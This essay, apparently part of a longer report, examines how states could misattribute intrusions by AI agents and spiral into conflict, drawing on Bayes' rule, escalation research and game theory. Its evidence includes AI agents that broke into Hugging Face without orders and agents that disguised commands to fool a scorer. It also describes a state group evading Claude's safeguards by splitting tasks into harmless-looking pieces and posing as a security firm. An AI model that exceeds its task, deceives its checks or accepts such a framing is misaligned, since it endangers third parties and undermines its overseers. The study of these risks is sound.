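Analysts often identify a hacking group by its habits, meaning the tools it prefers, the order in which it does things and the mistakes it repeats. AI agents weaken this method. In *Synthetic APTs*, Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) gave the same model, Claude Opus 4.6, the public profiles of five state hacking groups from Russia, China and North Korea and set it against AI defenders on practice networks. The agents broke into an ordinary business network in all ten attempts but failed in all ten on a better-protected military network. In the successful attempts, 55% to 80% of the techniques they used appeared in the profile of the group they were imitating.

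The agents also converged on a technique that appeared in none of the profiles. In eight of the ten successful attacks, they took over the defender's own management software and used it to send their commands. So the method can fail because one group can pass for another, or because different groups that use the same model can start to look alike. This means an agent that acts without orders could be mistaken for a state's even if it isn't imitating anyone. If A's intelligence service happens to use the same model as the company, B may recognise the agent's habits and attribute the action to the service.

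Balassone and colleagues conclude that this undermines attribution by habit altogether, but their test doesn't support so broad a conclusion. They scored the agents against the same public catalogue they had used to write the agents' instructions, and an intelligence service also keeps evidence that no catalogue contains. Attribution can also fail earlier. Lee (2026) recounts in *Dark models* that after an AI-run intrusion into Taiwan's government in July, the security firm that studied it could not tell which model the attackers had used, and Taiwan's officials named no source.

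Agents also have habits that can help identify them. *AgenTag* (2026) examined the changes that coding agents submit to software projects and found that the way an agent describes its work identifies it better than the code does. For some agents, this held even after the researchers removed the labels that agents use to sign their work, though Claude Code became hard to recognise. The test involved routine programming, and nobody has shown that the method works on an intrusion. If it did, B would learn at most which product had acted.

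Chocron and colleagues propose a more direct way to find the account. An investigator plants a distinctive phrase, such as an invented reference number, where the agent will read it, then asks the company that hosts the model to search a short stretch of its records for that phrase. This could have led Hugging Face to OpenAI much sooner. But the method depends on an honest host that answers requests, and it can't trace an agent that runs on its operator's own machines. B would also have to send its request to a company under A's jurisdiction during a standoff. Finally, the search identifies only an account and doesn't show whether the account's owner wanted the result.

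### Signs of an order

B can still look for signs in the intrusion itself that somebody planned it.

B can ask whether the target makes sense for a state. A power grid does, so the choice of target would not help clear A. Hugging Face also looked like a reasonable target for spies, and the choice seems odd only to someone who knows about the exercise. The agents' downloads included a private file from a hacking test much like their own, and an analyst who recognised it might have guessed that a test had gone wrong. But a skilled state could create the same impression by attacking something that resembles a test target. A covertly misaligned system trying to start a quarrel between A and B would choose a target that A's generals might plausibly have chosen.

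Even without deception, an attacker's restraint is ambiguous evidence of who decided on the attack. Adrien Carreira of Hugging Face told Forlini that every destructive command the agent sent to the company's cloud services was a dry run, which simulates an action without carrying it out. He took this as a sign that it "wasn't trying to break things". But Richard Clarke, a former American official whom Rid and Buchanan quote, saw restraint as the mark of a government. Stuxnet, the program that sabotaged Iranian centrifuges, checked that it had the right target before doing damage, and Clarke thought this showed that lawyers in Washington had shaped it. A cautious agent and a well-supervised intelligence service might therefore leave much the same traces.

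What happens to stolen material may be more informative. The July agents copied some of Hugging Face's private data into public datasets, partly so that other agents could fetch it. A spy service would normally keep such data private. But B would have to watch for months to learn whether anyone in A was using what the agent took. A state that expected B to watch could leave the material unused, or publish some of it to look careless. An agent with a hidden aim could do the same. If the agent only cuts the power, there may be no stolen material to follow.

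Working hours used to help investigators identify who was behind a cyberattack. American prosecutors who charged five Chinese officers in 2014 noted that the officers' systems were inactive at lunchtime, overnight and at weekends, Shanghai time. AI agents can run at any hour, and the worst day for Hugging Face was a Saturday. B can instead compare the timing of the outage with A's other moves. An outage just before A's troops advance would look as if A had ordered it. In a standoff, however, A's forces do something almost every day, so B will nearly always find a move close to the outage. The timing could also be deliberate, since a state could strike on a quiet day to hide its involvement and a misaligned system that follows the news could wait for the worst day.

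The best evidence may come from what A's leaders say to each other rather than from the intrusion itself. If B intercepts a call in which they sound baffled by the outage, that is strong evidence that they didn't order it, unless they suspect that B is listening. Intercepts could also mislead B. METR found that one of the July agents had sent hundreds of assignments to other agents, some of which delegated work in turn, and that the agents had developed commands such as HOLD and VETO. Rid and Buchanan treat a division of labour among intruders as a possible sign of a large organisation. If B read messages like these without knowing that AI agents had written them, it would see a chain of command and could wrongly assume that it was made up of people.

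A covertly misaligned system might also falsify the records that A's own explanation would rely on. In about 7% of the transcripts METR examined, agents disguised some of their actions by making one command appear in place of another. They were trying to fool the scorer rather than people, and every case METR found was a small and obvious test. METR looked for subtler cases and found none, but could not rule them out.

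## Why an observer may conclude that the state meant it

On the first evening, B's leaders will probably have some evidence about the intrusion but no proof of who decided on it. Their conclusion will depend on that evidence and on how likely they already thought A was to attack. Bayes' rule shows how to combine the two. It also shows how B could reason carefully, without prejudice against A, and still be much too sure that A meant it.

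### A worked example

Suppose B has traced the outage to A and only two explanations remain. Either A's government ordered it, or an AI agent did it without orders. Bayes' rule then takes this form:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The odds are the probability that the state ordered the act divided by the probability that it did not. The *likelihood ratio* is the probability of the evidence if the state ordered the act divided by the probability of the same evidence if it did not. The figures below are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

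In calm times B considers an unordered act four times as likely as an ordered one, so the odds that A ordered the attack, before the evidence, are 1 to 4. These are the *prior odds*. B then learns that the intruder worked skilfully and hid its tracks. The probability of seeing this is 0.6 if A ordered the attack and 0.1 if it didn't. The 0.1 assumes that most agents that overreach don't bother to hide. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.1, or 6. Multiplying 1/4 by 6 gives odds of 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.60 (1.5 divided by 2.5) that A ordered the attack.

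In a crisis, B thinks it as likely as not that A ordered the intrusion, so the prior odds are 1 to 1. The same evidence now gives odds of 6 to 1, or a probability of 0.86. B has learned nothing more about the intrusion, so the increase comes only from its greater suspicion of A.

Suppose that AI systems come to conceal themselves as states do, so that an unordered act would produce this evidence with probability 0.3. The likelihood ratio falls to 2, and the correct probabilities that A meant it fall to 0.33 in calm times and 0.67 in a crisis. If B still treats concealment as a sign of government action and keeps using the old ratio of 6, it will get 0.60 and 0.86, and so be overconfident that A meant it.

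Counting cases makes the error easier to see. Suppose there are 500 outages in calm times, of which A ordered 100 and agents caused 400 on their own. Of the outages A ordered, 60 look skilled and hidden. Of the other 400, 40 used to look that way, so A was behind 60 of the 100 outages that did. Now 120 of the 400 look that way, so A is behind only 60 of 180.

In calm times this error changes B's answer to whether A ordered the action from "probably not" to "probably". In a crisis B is right that an order is the more likely explanation, but it puts the chance of wrongly blaming A at one in seven when it is one in three.

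B's analysts may understandably keep the old ratio, because they learned it from years of human intruders. It is also hard to tell when the ratio has changed, since nobody counts the agents that hide best. The agent in AISI's test that used false names and an anonymity network suggests that 0.1 may already be too low, but one exercise with the safeguards off can't show by how much. Analysts who notice the change may still adjust too little. Richards Heuer, who wrote a handbook on the psychology of analysis for the CIA, calls this *anchoring*. According to his chapter *Biases in Estimating Probabilities*, people start from a convenient first estimate and typically don't move far enough from it when new information arrives.

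The same chapter warns that people commonly ignore prior probabilities. In the example, an analyst who did so would in effect use prior odds of 1:1 and put the probability at 0.86 even in calm times. B could also count the standoff twice. If the standoff has already raised the prior odds from 1:4 to 1:1, B can't then treat the outage's timing as further evidence against A.

### What sets the prior

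The prior odds should reflect how often governments order such attacks compared with how often AI agents carry them out unprompted. Governments do use AI to attack, so B would be foolish to start by assuming that an AI-run intrusion is an accident.

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation that the company detected that September and attributes with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and got into a few of them. People chose the targets, and Claude then looked for weaknesses, wrote code to exploit them, collected passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work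 and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each intrusion.

This case makes B's task harder. First, signs that an AI agent did nearly everything are now only weak evidence in A's favour, because a state-directed operation can leave them too. Second, the group got round Claude's safeguards by breaking the attack into harmless-looking tasks and telling the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm testing its defences. The transcripts of a state's attack might therefore contain a model's remarks about taking part in a test, as the transcripts of the agents that overreached in 2026 did.

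In a more recent case, American officials think hackers tied to China were most likely behind several breaches of US government networks, according to a New York Times report of 4 December relayed in Constantin's *China-linked hackers used Artex to breach CIA and FBI systems* (2026). The officials had suspected China the month before and have since become more confident, but the Times could not say how serious the breaches were. The hackers used Artex, a program whose AI agents automate much of an intrusion, and probably also broke into the FBI's National Crime Information Center and the Agriculture Department. Inquisitr's *China-linked hackers likely used AI tool Artex to breach CIA and FBI* (2026) describes the CIA's system as unclassified and used for analysing open sources, whereas the headline of The Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches* called the systems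 classified. Reuters could not independently verify the Times report. AsiaOne's *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports* (2026) adds that Beijing generally denies such allegations.

The use of Artex is weak evidence of who is behind an attack. According to Constantin, a Chinese engineer released it in the summer of 2026 as a tool for defenders, and others adapted it for attacks. Microsoft has reported that Chinese state-aligned groups use it. The engineer withdrew the public code in October, but the FBI says that copies and modified versions are still circulating. The officials presumably have other evidence for the link to China, since many suspects could have used the tool.

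These two cases show that the odds that an act was ordered are well above zero, but not how high they are. Both cases were espionage, whereas B needs to know how often states cut off electricity, which they have more reason to avoid. A has more reason to order sabotage during a standoff, so B can reasonably raise its prior somewhat. But if a government under pressure also gives its AI agents more freedom with less testing, unordered acts will become more common too, and the odds will rise by less than B expects.

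B's own records may be skewed as well. Most of the known intrusions of 2026 that nobody ordered came to light because the developers or testers admitted to them. When nobody admits to such an intrusion, the victim may well attribute it to a state or a criminal group. Each one wrongly attributed to a state makes state attacks look more common than they are, which raises B's prior that a state is behind the next case.

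An observer's conclusion also depends heavily on which country the system comes from. Stella Biderman, who heads the AI research nonprofit EleutherAI, told The Washington Post that if the model that broke into Hugging Face had been Chinese, the intrusion "would be considered an act of cyberwarfare", a remark quoted in NonZero's *Trump and the AI rational actor problem*. Nobody has been able to observe such a reaction, but her guess is plausible, and it concerns the prior in the example. American analysts would see the same traces but read them against a history of suspected Chinese hacking. That history could justify a higher prior, but not the certainty that "considered an act of cyberwarfare" implies.

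### The tendency to see a plan

So far, B's mistake has come from using an outdated number. Psychologists and political scientists have also found tendencies that would push B further toward the same conclusion.

In *Hypotheses on Misperception* (1968), Jervis proposes that decision-makers tend to see other states as more hostile than they are, and their behaviour as "more centralized, disciplined, and coordinated than it is". One reason is that officials know from daily experience how much of their own government's policy comes from bargaining, misunderstanding and people ignoring instructions, but they see only the results of another government's policy. They then make up a rational explanation for those results that they would never accept for their own government's policy. Jervis also suggests that when another state's action harms decision-makers, they are apt to think the harm was its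 purpose.

His example from Samoa is close to the case of A and B. In the late 1880s, the United States and Germany were trying to settle a dispute over the islands while their agents there kept provoking each other. Each government tended to assume that its own agents were following instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. As a result, both governments grew more suspicious of each other over acts that neither had ordered.

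Jervis adds that people often count evidence as proof of their theory when it fits a rival theory just as well. In April 1940 the British and the Norwegians detected German ships heading towards Norway. They expected the ships to try to break out into the Atlantic, and the early course seemed to confirm it. But ships invading Norway would have taken the same course, so the likelihood ratio was about 1 and the sighting should not have changed anyone's mind. The invasion surprised both countries. B would make the same mistake if it treated the choice of a power grid as proof of an order, when an agent on a misdirected exercise might also have chosen one.

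Heuer reached similar conclusions from experimental psychology. *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (Center for the Study of Intelligence, 1999), another chapter of his handbook, argues that people prefer causes to accidents because a cause makes a better story. During the Second World War, Londoners chose where to live based on theories about where German bombs would fall, although the pattern of hits later proved to be close to random. People also expect large effects to have large causes. A government's decision therefore seems a more fitting cause for a blackout across part of a country than a company giving its mock target the wrong name.

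Heuer concedes that analysts know blunders and badly executed orders happen. But evidence of a blunder rarely turns up in time. It comes out years later, in memoirs and released documents, whereas analysts can explain an event as part of a deliberate plan right away. He expects people who know a country's circumstances well to be less prone to the bias, although specialists sometimes take that country's side. By the same reasoning, B's leaders should have an adviser present who knows how AI agents go wrong.

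An AI agent's intrusion also differs from the bombs in London because it follows a real pattern. An analyst who has learned to ask "could this be random?" will rightly answer no, but may then conclude that A planned the intrusion, so the analyst would do better to ask whose plan it was.

Jervis's essay illustrates its hypotheses with historical examples, which an author can usually find by looking for them. In 2022 the political scientist Joshua Kertzer and three colleagues published experiments on several biases that make people more hawkish, including the readiness to see intent. *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results* (2026) describes how they tested that readiness. Participants judged whether a costly event was deliberate hostility or an accident, or said they were uncertain, and the researchers varied the number of deaths it caused. Some participants judged alone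 and others in groups, with or without a hierarchy. Harvard Gazette's *Would Russia have invaded if only Putin made the call* (2022) reports that none of these arrangements reduced the hawkish bias, and that Kertzer thought groups sometimes do worse than individuals. If that holds for governments, B cannot rely on a cabinet meeting to correct one minister's mistake.

It is less certain to hold for governments, because most such experiments use members of the public. *Out of the Loop Again* (2025) cites another study by Kertzer, which compared the public with elites in 162 pairs of experiments. The effects on the two groups differed in direction in fewer than 2% of the pairs, and in size in little more than 10%. But other researchers have found fairly large gaps between the two groups on nuclear questions, which matter most in a standoff between nuclear powers.

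In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (2025), Dartmouth political scientist Jeffrey Friedman analyses more than 60,000 judgments by about 2,000 national security officials from over forty countries that are NATO allies or partners. The officials were overwhelmingly overconfident. They were also prone to false positives, tending to accept false statements as true. Dartmouth's *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (2025) explains how Friedman showed this. He asked half of one group for the chances that the Islamic State had killed more civilians than Boko Haram since 2010, and asked the other half for the chances that Boko Haram had killed more. If people lean towards whatever statement they are asked about, the two halves' answers will add up to more than 100%.

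Friedman's result is useful to B, although the questions don't test how officials read a rival's motives. A leader who asks "what are the chances that A ordered this?" may get a higher estimate of A's guilt than one who asks "what are the chances that nobody did?" B could quickly put each question to a separate team. Friedman also found that officials' answers improved substantially after two minutes of training, in which they saw data on how overconfident such judgments usually are. But the training might not help much with the outage, because it corrects how sure analysts are in general and doesn't teach them how well AI agents now hide.

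### The U-2 over Cuba

On 27 October 1962, at the height of the Cuban missile crisis, a Soviet missile shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba and killed its pilot, Major Rudolf Anderson. Two Soviet generals on the island had given the order without instructions from Moscow, after they failed to reach their commander.

In a discussion that he secretly taped, President Kennedy and his advisers took the shooting as an escalation by the Soviet leadership. Jervis's hypothesis about centralisation would predict this interpretation. The group knew that Soviet crews operated the missiles and that earlier U-2 flights had come back safely, so a change of orders from Moscow seemed the natural explanation. The shooting also came hours after a message in which the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, hardened his terms.

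But the bias did not fully take hold. Kennedy asked how the shootdown fit with the more conciliatory letter Khrushchev had sent the night before, and his defence secretary, Robert McNamara, admitted that he didn't know how to interpret it. The mismatch was a clue that Khrushchev had not ordered the shootdown, since a leader looking for a way out has little reason to order a provocation. Kennedy's advisers had earlier agreed that the US should respond to such a loss by striking the missile site, but he put off the strike.

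Khrushchev seems to have been confused too. The next day he wrote to Fidel Castro as if the Cubans had fired the missile. If Kennedy had telephoned him that evening and asked who gave the order, Khrushchev might have sincerely given the wrong answer. Americans did not hear the story from Soviet participants until the late 1980s, about 25 years later, which supports Heuer's point about memoirs.

### Solar Sunrise

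In February 1998 intruders broke into unclassified American military computers while the United States was sending troops and aircraft to the Gulf for a possible attack on Iraq, which was obstructing United Nations weapons inspectors. Some of the intruders' traffic passed through an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates. American officials suspected Iraq, and the deputy defence secretary, John Hamre, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen. Investigators, who named the case Solar Sunrise, traced it within about a month to two teenagers in California and an eighteen-year-old in Israel who had been coaching them.

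Suspicion of Iraq was reasonable at first, because the crisis had made an Iraqi attack more likely. But the evidence supported it much less than it seemed to. Hackers of every kind send their traffic through other countries, so teenagers were about as likely as Iraqi agents to connect through the Emirates. The intruders had used a well-known flaw in a common operating system, for which a fix was available, and that hardly required a government. The timing was the reason for suspecting Iraq in the first place, so it could not also confirm the suspicion.

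The Pentagon's mistake resembles the one in the worked example. Officials associated an organised attack on many military computers with a state, and had not allowed for how easily amateurs could by then carry one out. They had a month to identify the attackers, and investigators could search houses in California. B would have to investigate in A's territory, perhaps within hours.

### When suspicion is reasonable

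In both cases American leaders suspected a government and then waited. Presidents Clinton and Bush also waited, with less reason for doubt, after a boat full of explosives killed American sailors on the destroyer USS Cole in 2000. *Can you have it both ways* recounts that the United States suspected al Qaeda, but both presidents held back for lack of firm proof. The article nevertheless argues that anger makes the victims of an unclaimed attack surer of the culprit than the evidence allows, and it reports a survey experiment that supports this. The same could happen after the outage, which would also be an unclaimed attack.

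Some specialists expect governments to be careful about AI as well. NonZero imagines someone using a hacking agent to black out part of the American grid and China getting the blame. Shashank Joshi of The Economist replied that such a false accusation is unlikely, and an unnamed AI policy specialist wrote that "we wouldn't jump to a conclusion". NonZero answers that both replies assume a president who appoints honest intelligence officials and listens to them. Joshi's view is plausible for calm times, and the record of 1998 and 2000 gives it some support. It is harder to rely on in a standoff, when crisis stability may be low.

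Suspicion can also be reasonable. Jervis points out that leaders who overestimate hostility would not necessarily do better by correcting the habit. They have to weigh the probability and harm of needless tension against the probability and harm of trusting a state that is about to attack. If missing a real attack would be much worse than a false alarm, B should take precautions even when an attack is fairly unlikely. At a probability of 0.33, it would be sensible to disconnect other power stations from outside networks and call in the engineers, even if B doesn't believe an attack is coming.

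This argument justifies acting on a low probability, but not believing a higher one. If, to be safe, B both raises its estimate from 0.33 to 0.60 and sets a low threshold for acting, it has allowed for the same danger twice. In *Why Hawks Win*, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the political scientist Jonathan Renshon similarly think it reasonable to demand much better than even odds before accepting a dangerous adversary's promises, but they argue that the biases they studied go beyond such prudence and that nobody chose them after careful thought.

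The argument also depends on how B acts on its suspicion. If B only disconnects some power stations, a false alarm does little harm, and mainly to B itself. Retaliation ought to require much stronger evidence, because a false alarm would then mean that B had deliberately attacked a state that had not attacked it.

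## How one misread action can start a spiral

How sure B should be before it retaliates depends on what it would gain by hitting back at a state that attacked it, and what it would lose by hitting one that didn't. If p is the probability that A ordered the outage, retaliation pays on average when p × gain is greater than (1 − p) × loss. That is the same as

p > loss ÷ (gain + loss)

Suppose that B gains 1 from answering a real attack, because doing so may discourage the next one, and loses 3 from striking an innocent A, because that could start a needless war. The threshold is then 3 ÷ (1 + 3), or 0.75.

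In the worked example, B used an outdated likelihood ratio and put the probability that A intended the action at 0.60 in calm times and 0.86 in a crisis. B therefore waits in calm times and strikes in a crisis, expecting to gain 0.43. With the correct ratio, its crisis estimate would have been 0.67, and it would have waited because striking would have had an expected loss of 0.33. The error does less harm in calm times because the correct estimate of 0.33 and the mistaken 0.60 are both below the threshold for striking.

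*Deterrence with Imperfect Attribution* (Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, 2020) derives an equivalent rule for a state that can't be certain who attacked it, and one example in the paper has the same threshold of three-quarters. No government knows its own figures this exactly, and those figures depend on the response it is considering. Governments have usually responded to cyberattacks with limited measures or not at all.

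### The fear of a second blow

This calculation assumes that B loses nothing by waiting. But if B thinks the outage is the first step of a larger attack, striking now might also prevent the next step. If preventing it is worth another 2 to B, the gain from striking a guilty A rises from 1 to 3, and the threshold falls to 3 ÷ (3 + 3), or 0.50. B now strikes in the crisis even with the correct estimate of 0.67, so better analysis of how AI agents behave would no longer be enough to stop it.

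In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), the economist Thomas Schelling described the underlying problem as the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. He imagined a householder who goes downstairs at night with a gun and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer that the burglar leave quietly, but either may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to. Schelling asked whether a temptation to strike first that was too small to start a war by itself could grow as each side took the other's temptation into account. In *Cycles of Conflict* (2014), Acemoglu and Wolitzky trace the idea to Thucydides, who thought the Peloponnesian War became inevitable because each side believed it was and did not want to give up the first move.

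Schelling was writing about decisions that people make, but an act that nobody ordered could start the same process before either government felt any temptation to attack. After the outage, B disperses its aircraft and raises its alert level. A's generals don't know about the agent, so they see B preparing for war for no apparent reason. They raise their own alert level, which B takes as confirmation that the outage was only the beginning. B now expects the second blow sooner, so its threshold falls again.

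### Command networks, warning systems and power grids

B's fear of a second attack will depend on what the agent has damaged. Posen, who studied inadvertent escalation in conventional wars between nuclear powers, named three main causes: the security dilemma, the confusion of war, and offensive military doctrine. James Johnson's *Inadvertent escalation in the age of intelligence machines* (2021) applies all three to AI, but it covers weapons, cyberattacks and disinformation that people direct with AI's help. The examples below extend the argument to AI systems that nobody directed.

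A *security dilemma* arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another less secure, and the second state can't tell whether those efforts are defensive. Johnson argues that nuclear powers are especially sensitive to possible threats to their nuclear forces, and that several use the same command systems for nuclear and conventional weapons. An attack on those systems could create "use it or lose it" pressure to launch nuclear weapons before losing the ability to do so. Johnson allows that the attack might be an error in a limited conventional operation. An AI agent could create the same pressure if it entered B's command network just to look for passwords or computing power. B would know that an intruder from A might be able to block its orders, but it wouldn't know that the intruder wasn't trying to.

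The confusion of war, which strategists call the *fog of war* after the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz, makes it hard to control one's own forces and to judge what the other side's forces are doing. Johnson adds that it increases the fear of surprise attack. An unordered act against warning systems would add to this confusion more than almost anything else. If an agent shut down B's early-warning radars, B would lose its means of checking whether missiles were on their way, and an attacker would also disable those radars first. Few civilian tasks would lead an agent to a radar network, so B would be right to treat the shutdown as stronger evidence of an order than a blackout would be, but it would also have less time to find out if it was wrong.

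*Offensive doctrine* means plans to win by striking early and hard. Johnson argues that military organisations tend to favour such plans, and that both the United States and China lean towards using cyberweapons pre-emptively. If B's war plan begins with cyberattacks on A's electricity supply, B's officers will find it easy to see the outage as the first step in A's war plan.

Johnson also draws on prospect theory, the finding that people take greater risks to avoid or recover a loss than to make a gain. B has already suffered a loss in the blackout, so its leaders might strike at a probability below the threshold. Public anger could make a strike more likely. In 2019, after a terrorist attack in Indian-administered Kashmir, false reports and doctored images spread on social media during an Indian election campaign and added to calls for retaliation against Pakistan.

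Johnson bases much of his case on theory and the writings of military analysts. He acknowledges that nobody has tested the effect of the new disinformation techniques in a nuclear crisis. His argument about command networks is the most convincing, because it depends only on a vulnerable network and a government that fears losing control of its weapons.

### Deterrence when the attacker is uncertain

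B could announce in advance that it will punish any attack on its grid. The threat can't prevent attacks that no government ordered, but it may affect how governments behave.

In a mathematical model by Baliga and colleagues, one of several potential attackers may get an opportunity to strike a defender. The defender sees imperfect evidence of whether an attack occurred and who did it, and then decides whom to punish. It can miss an attack, blame the wrong attacker, or see an attack where there was none. Baliga and colleagues cite a false alarm from 2018, when the Democratic National Committee told the FBI about an apparent Russian attempt on its voter database. The Michigan Democratic Party had hired the hackers to simulate a Russian intrusion.

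Their main result is that attackers can hide behind one another. When one becomes more aggressive, the defender suspects it more and the others less. The others then face less retaliation, so they attack more too. American officials say, for example, that Russian military intelligence used North Korean internet addresses when it attacked the 2018 Winter Olympics, and North Korea was already a likely suspect.

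Baliga and colleagues do not discuss AI, and every attacker in their model weighs the risk of punishment. But their reasoning can be extended to AI agents that often attack without orders, which would be like an extra attacker that no threat can deter. B would suspect governments less after each attack and punish them less often, so a government would have more reason to order an attack and blame an AI system. By making allowances for accidents, B would sometimes leave a guilty state unpunished.

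In the model, better attribution can also weaken deterrence. In one example, a single attacker strikes a quarter of the time. The defender then learns to recognise a piece of code that only this attacker uses, though it can't always find it. When it doesn't, it is more inclined to suspect a false alarm, and the probability that it retaliates falls from two-thirds to one-third. The attacker now strikes a third of the time. Something similar could happen if B learned to recognise the habits of A's cyber command. B would be less likely to punish A for an agent's mistake, but the cyber command would have more to gain from operations that didn't follow those habits.

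Baliga and colleagues nevertheless find that a defender does better if it can commit to a policy in advance. That policy usually involves more retaliation than the defender would otherwise choose, but may involve less after an attack whose source is especially unclear. In their National Interest article *The Case for a Cyber Deterrence Plan that Works*, Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky therefore advise against "swinging a big cudgel in response to every cyberattack", because this could hit the wrong party and lead to a catastrophic conflict. For B, this would mean promising severe punishment only for attacks it can trace to an order, not for every intrusion from A.

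In this model, however, the game ends when the defender retaliates. The defender takes a fixed loss for punishing an innocent state, and that state never hits back. According to Baliga and colleagues, the United States sent a strike team to Abu Dhabi during the Solar Sunrise investigation. How much a raid there harmed the United States would have depended on how others responded.

### How a spiral starts and stops

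In Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model, two groups take turns acting peacefully or aggressively. Each prefers to act the way it expects the other to act. There is a small chance that a group is hostile by nature and always acts aggressively, and a small chance that a peaceful act looks aggressive. The group whose turn it is sees only how the other's last act looked, and doesn't know how the conflict began.

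Suppose that h is the probability, before any evidence, that the other group is hostile by nature, and e is the probability that a peaceful act looks aggressive. A group that sees aggression on turn t should put the probability that the other side is hostile at

h ÷ (h + (1 − h) × (1 − (1 − e)^t))

Here (1 − e)^t is the probability that nobody has misread anything in t turns. If h is 0.1 and e is 0.05 (figures chosen only for illustration), the first aggressive-looking act raises the probability of hostility from 0.10 to 0.69. The group responds aggressively, the other side responds in kind, and a spiral begins. But each turn is another chance for a mistake, so the probability of hostility falls to just under 0.30 by the sixth turn and 0.22 by the tenth. At some point it is low enough for one side to risk a peaceful act, and if the other isn't hostile, the spiral ends.

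The model can represent errors other than misperception. Acemoglu and Wolitzky mention leaders who mistakenly do something other than what they intended, and extremists within a peaceful group who act aggressively. Their examples are people, but an AI agent that acts without orders would have the same effect in the equations. One of their historical cases comes close to a rival misreading an act that no one ordered. In 1948 the murder of the Colombian Liberal leader Jorge Eliécer Gaitán brought mobs onto the streets of Bogotá. The governing Conservatives took the unrest for a Liberal move against them, and civil war followed.

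In the model, rarer mistakes are unlikely to solve the problem by themselves. If peaceful acts rarely look aggressive, an act that does look aggressive is strong evidence of aggression, and a spiral lasts much longer once it has begun. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that as the chance of error approaches zero, the average loss from conflict between two peaceful groups does not approach zero unless their initial suspicion of each other does too. For A and B, this suggests that more reliable AI systems would cause fewer crises, but that B would find it harder to believe that any particular outage was an accident.

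Relying on the spiral to end by itself would also be rash. The conflicts that Acemoglu and Wolitzky use as illustrations, such as those in Northern Ireland and the Balkans, lasted for years. In their basic model, conflict does not become more severe from one turn to the next and both sides survive to take another turn, but two nuclear powers might not survive six turns.

A spiral could end much sooner if one side learned that it had started the conflict. That side would realise that the other's aggression was only a response, and would go back to acting peacefully. In the model, neither group can learn this because its members see little of the past. A's government has a different problem, which is that it never knew how the conflict began.

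### Why contrition fails

Research on the repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how one accident can start a cycle of retaliation. In each round of this game, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each does better in the short run by defecting, but both do better if they cooperate than if they both defect. A simple strategy called tit for tat, which cooperates at first and then copies the other player's last move, did very well in computer tournaments organised by the political scientist Robert Axelrod. But if two players use this strategy and one defects by accident, the other defects in response, and they take turns defecting until another accident interrupts the pattern.

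Wu and Axelrod (1995), in *How to Cope with Noise in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, compared three ways of dealing with such accidents. A generous player leaves some defections unpunished. A contrite player that has defected by mistake accepts one punishment without hitting back. A Pavlov player changes its choice whenever its last result was poor. Pavlov was not robust. Generosity worked well against players that had not adapted to accidents, but when the other players had adapted, contrition worked even better because it restored cooperation quickly without letting them take advantage.

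Contrition depends on knowing that one has made a mistake. None of this research is about AI, but it is easy to work out what happens if A and B both use the contrite strategy and A's agent causes the accident:

| Round | If A knows what its agent did | If A does not know |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent harms B | The agent harms B |
| 2 | B punishes A, and A accepts it | B punishes A, which thinks it has done nothing |
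| 3 | Both cooperate | A punishes B |
| 4 | Both cooperate | B punishes A |

If A doesn't know that its AI acted without orders, both states follow the contrite strategy faithfully and still end up in the endless exchange it was meant to prevent, because each believes the other broke the peace. Boerlijst, Nowak and Sigmund found in *The logic of contrition* (1997) that the strategy recovers well from errors in carrying out a move but is vulnerable to errors in perception. Both errors occur here, since A's side has made a move that its government didn't choose, and the government is wrong about what its own side has done.

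*Don't Look Back in Anger*, a study of states with conflicting versions of their history, describes how neither side will apologise because "each side thinks they are owed an apology". The study also notes that theories of cooperation usually assume both players know the history of the game. That is a poor assumption for AI incidents, because OpenAI took nine days to discover that its agents had broken into Hugging Face.

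The delay does harm even if A eventually finds the truth, because by the third round A has ordered an attack. When the company's records turn up, A can apologise for the outage, but it must also explain a strike it did order, and B now has genuine evidence of A's hostility.

Generosity doesn't require either state to know who started the conflict. B could choose not to answer a first blow, or A could hold off on answering B's retaliation until companies in A had searched their records. A few days' patience from A might be enough to change the second column of the table into the first. But that is a lot to ask of a government whose country has just been attacked for no reason it can see, and a rival that knew about this patience could exploit it.

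### Sabotage as a policy

Spirals would be harder to avoid if states adopted a policy of sabotaging each other's AI projects. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes such an arrangement and calls it *mutual assured AI malfunction*, by analogy with the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. If one state tries to gain overwhelming power through AI, its rivals disable the project. They might begin by spying and covertly interfering with the AI's training, then launch cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply, and finally bomb the data centres. The expectation of sabotage is supposed to deter each state from trying.

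Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue that this is already roughly the situation, because large data centres are hard to hide and easy to damage. They think a state has good reason to stop a rival's project, because it would be in danger whether the rival kept control of a vastly superior AI or lost it. They also want states to make clear which actions would bring which response, so that limited sabotage doesn't grow into a war. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) give the general idea qualified support in *Against racing to AGI*. They count preventive war among the catastrophic risks of a race to build artificial general intelligence, but think cooperation, and "perhaps carefully crafted deterrence measures", would be much safer than racing.

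Critics doubt that the threat would work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop a rival's programme. They find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with another nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity, but they think either might take the risk if its rival were clearly about to gain a decisive advantage. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also doubt the proposal in their 2025 reply, *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute was more constructive and set out what would have to change for the arrangement to meet the conditions for deterrence.

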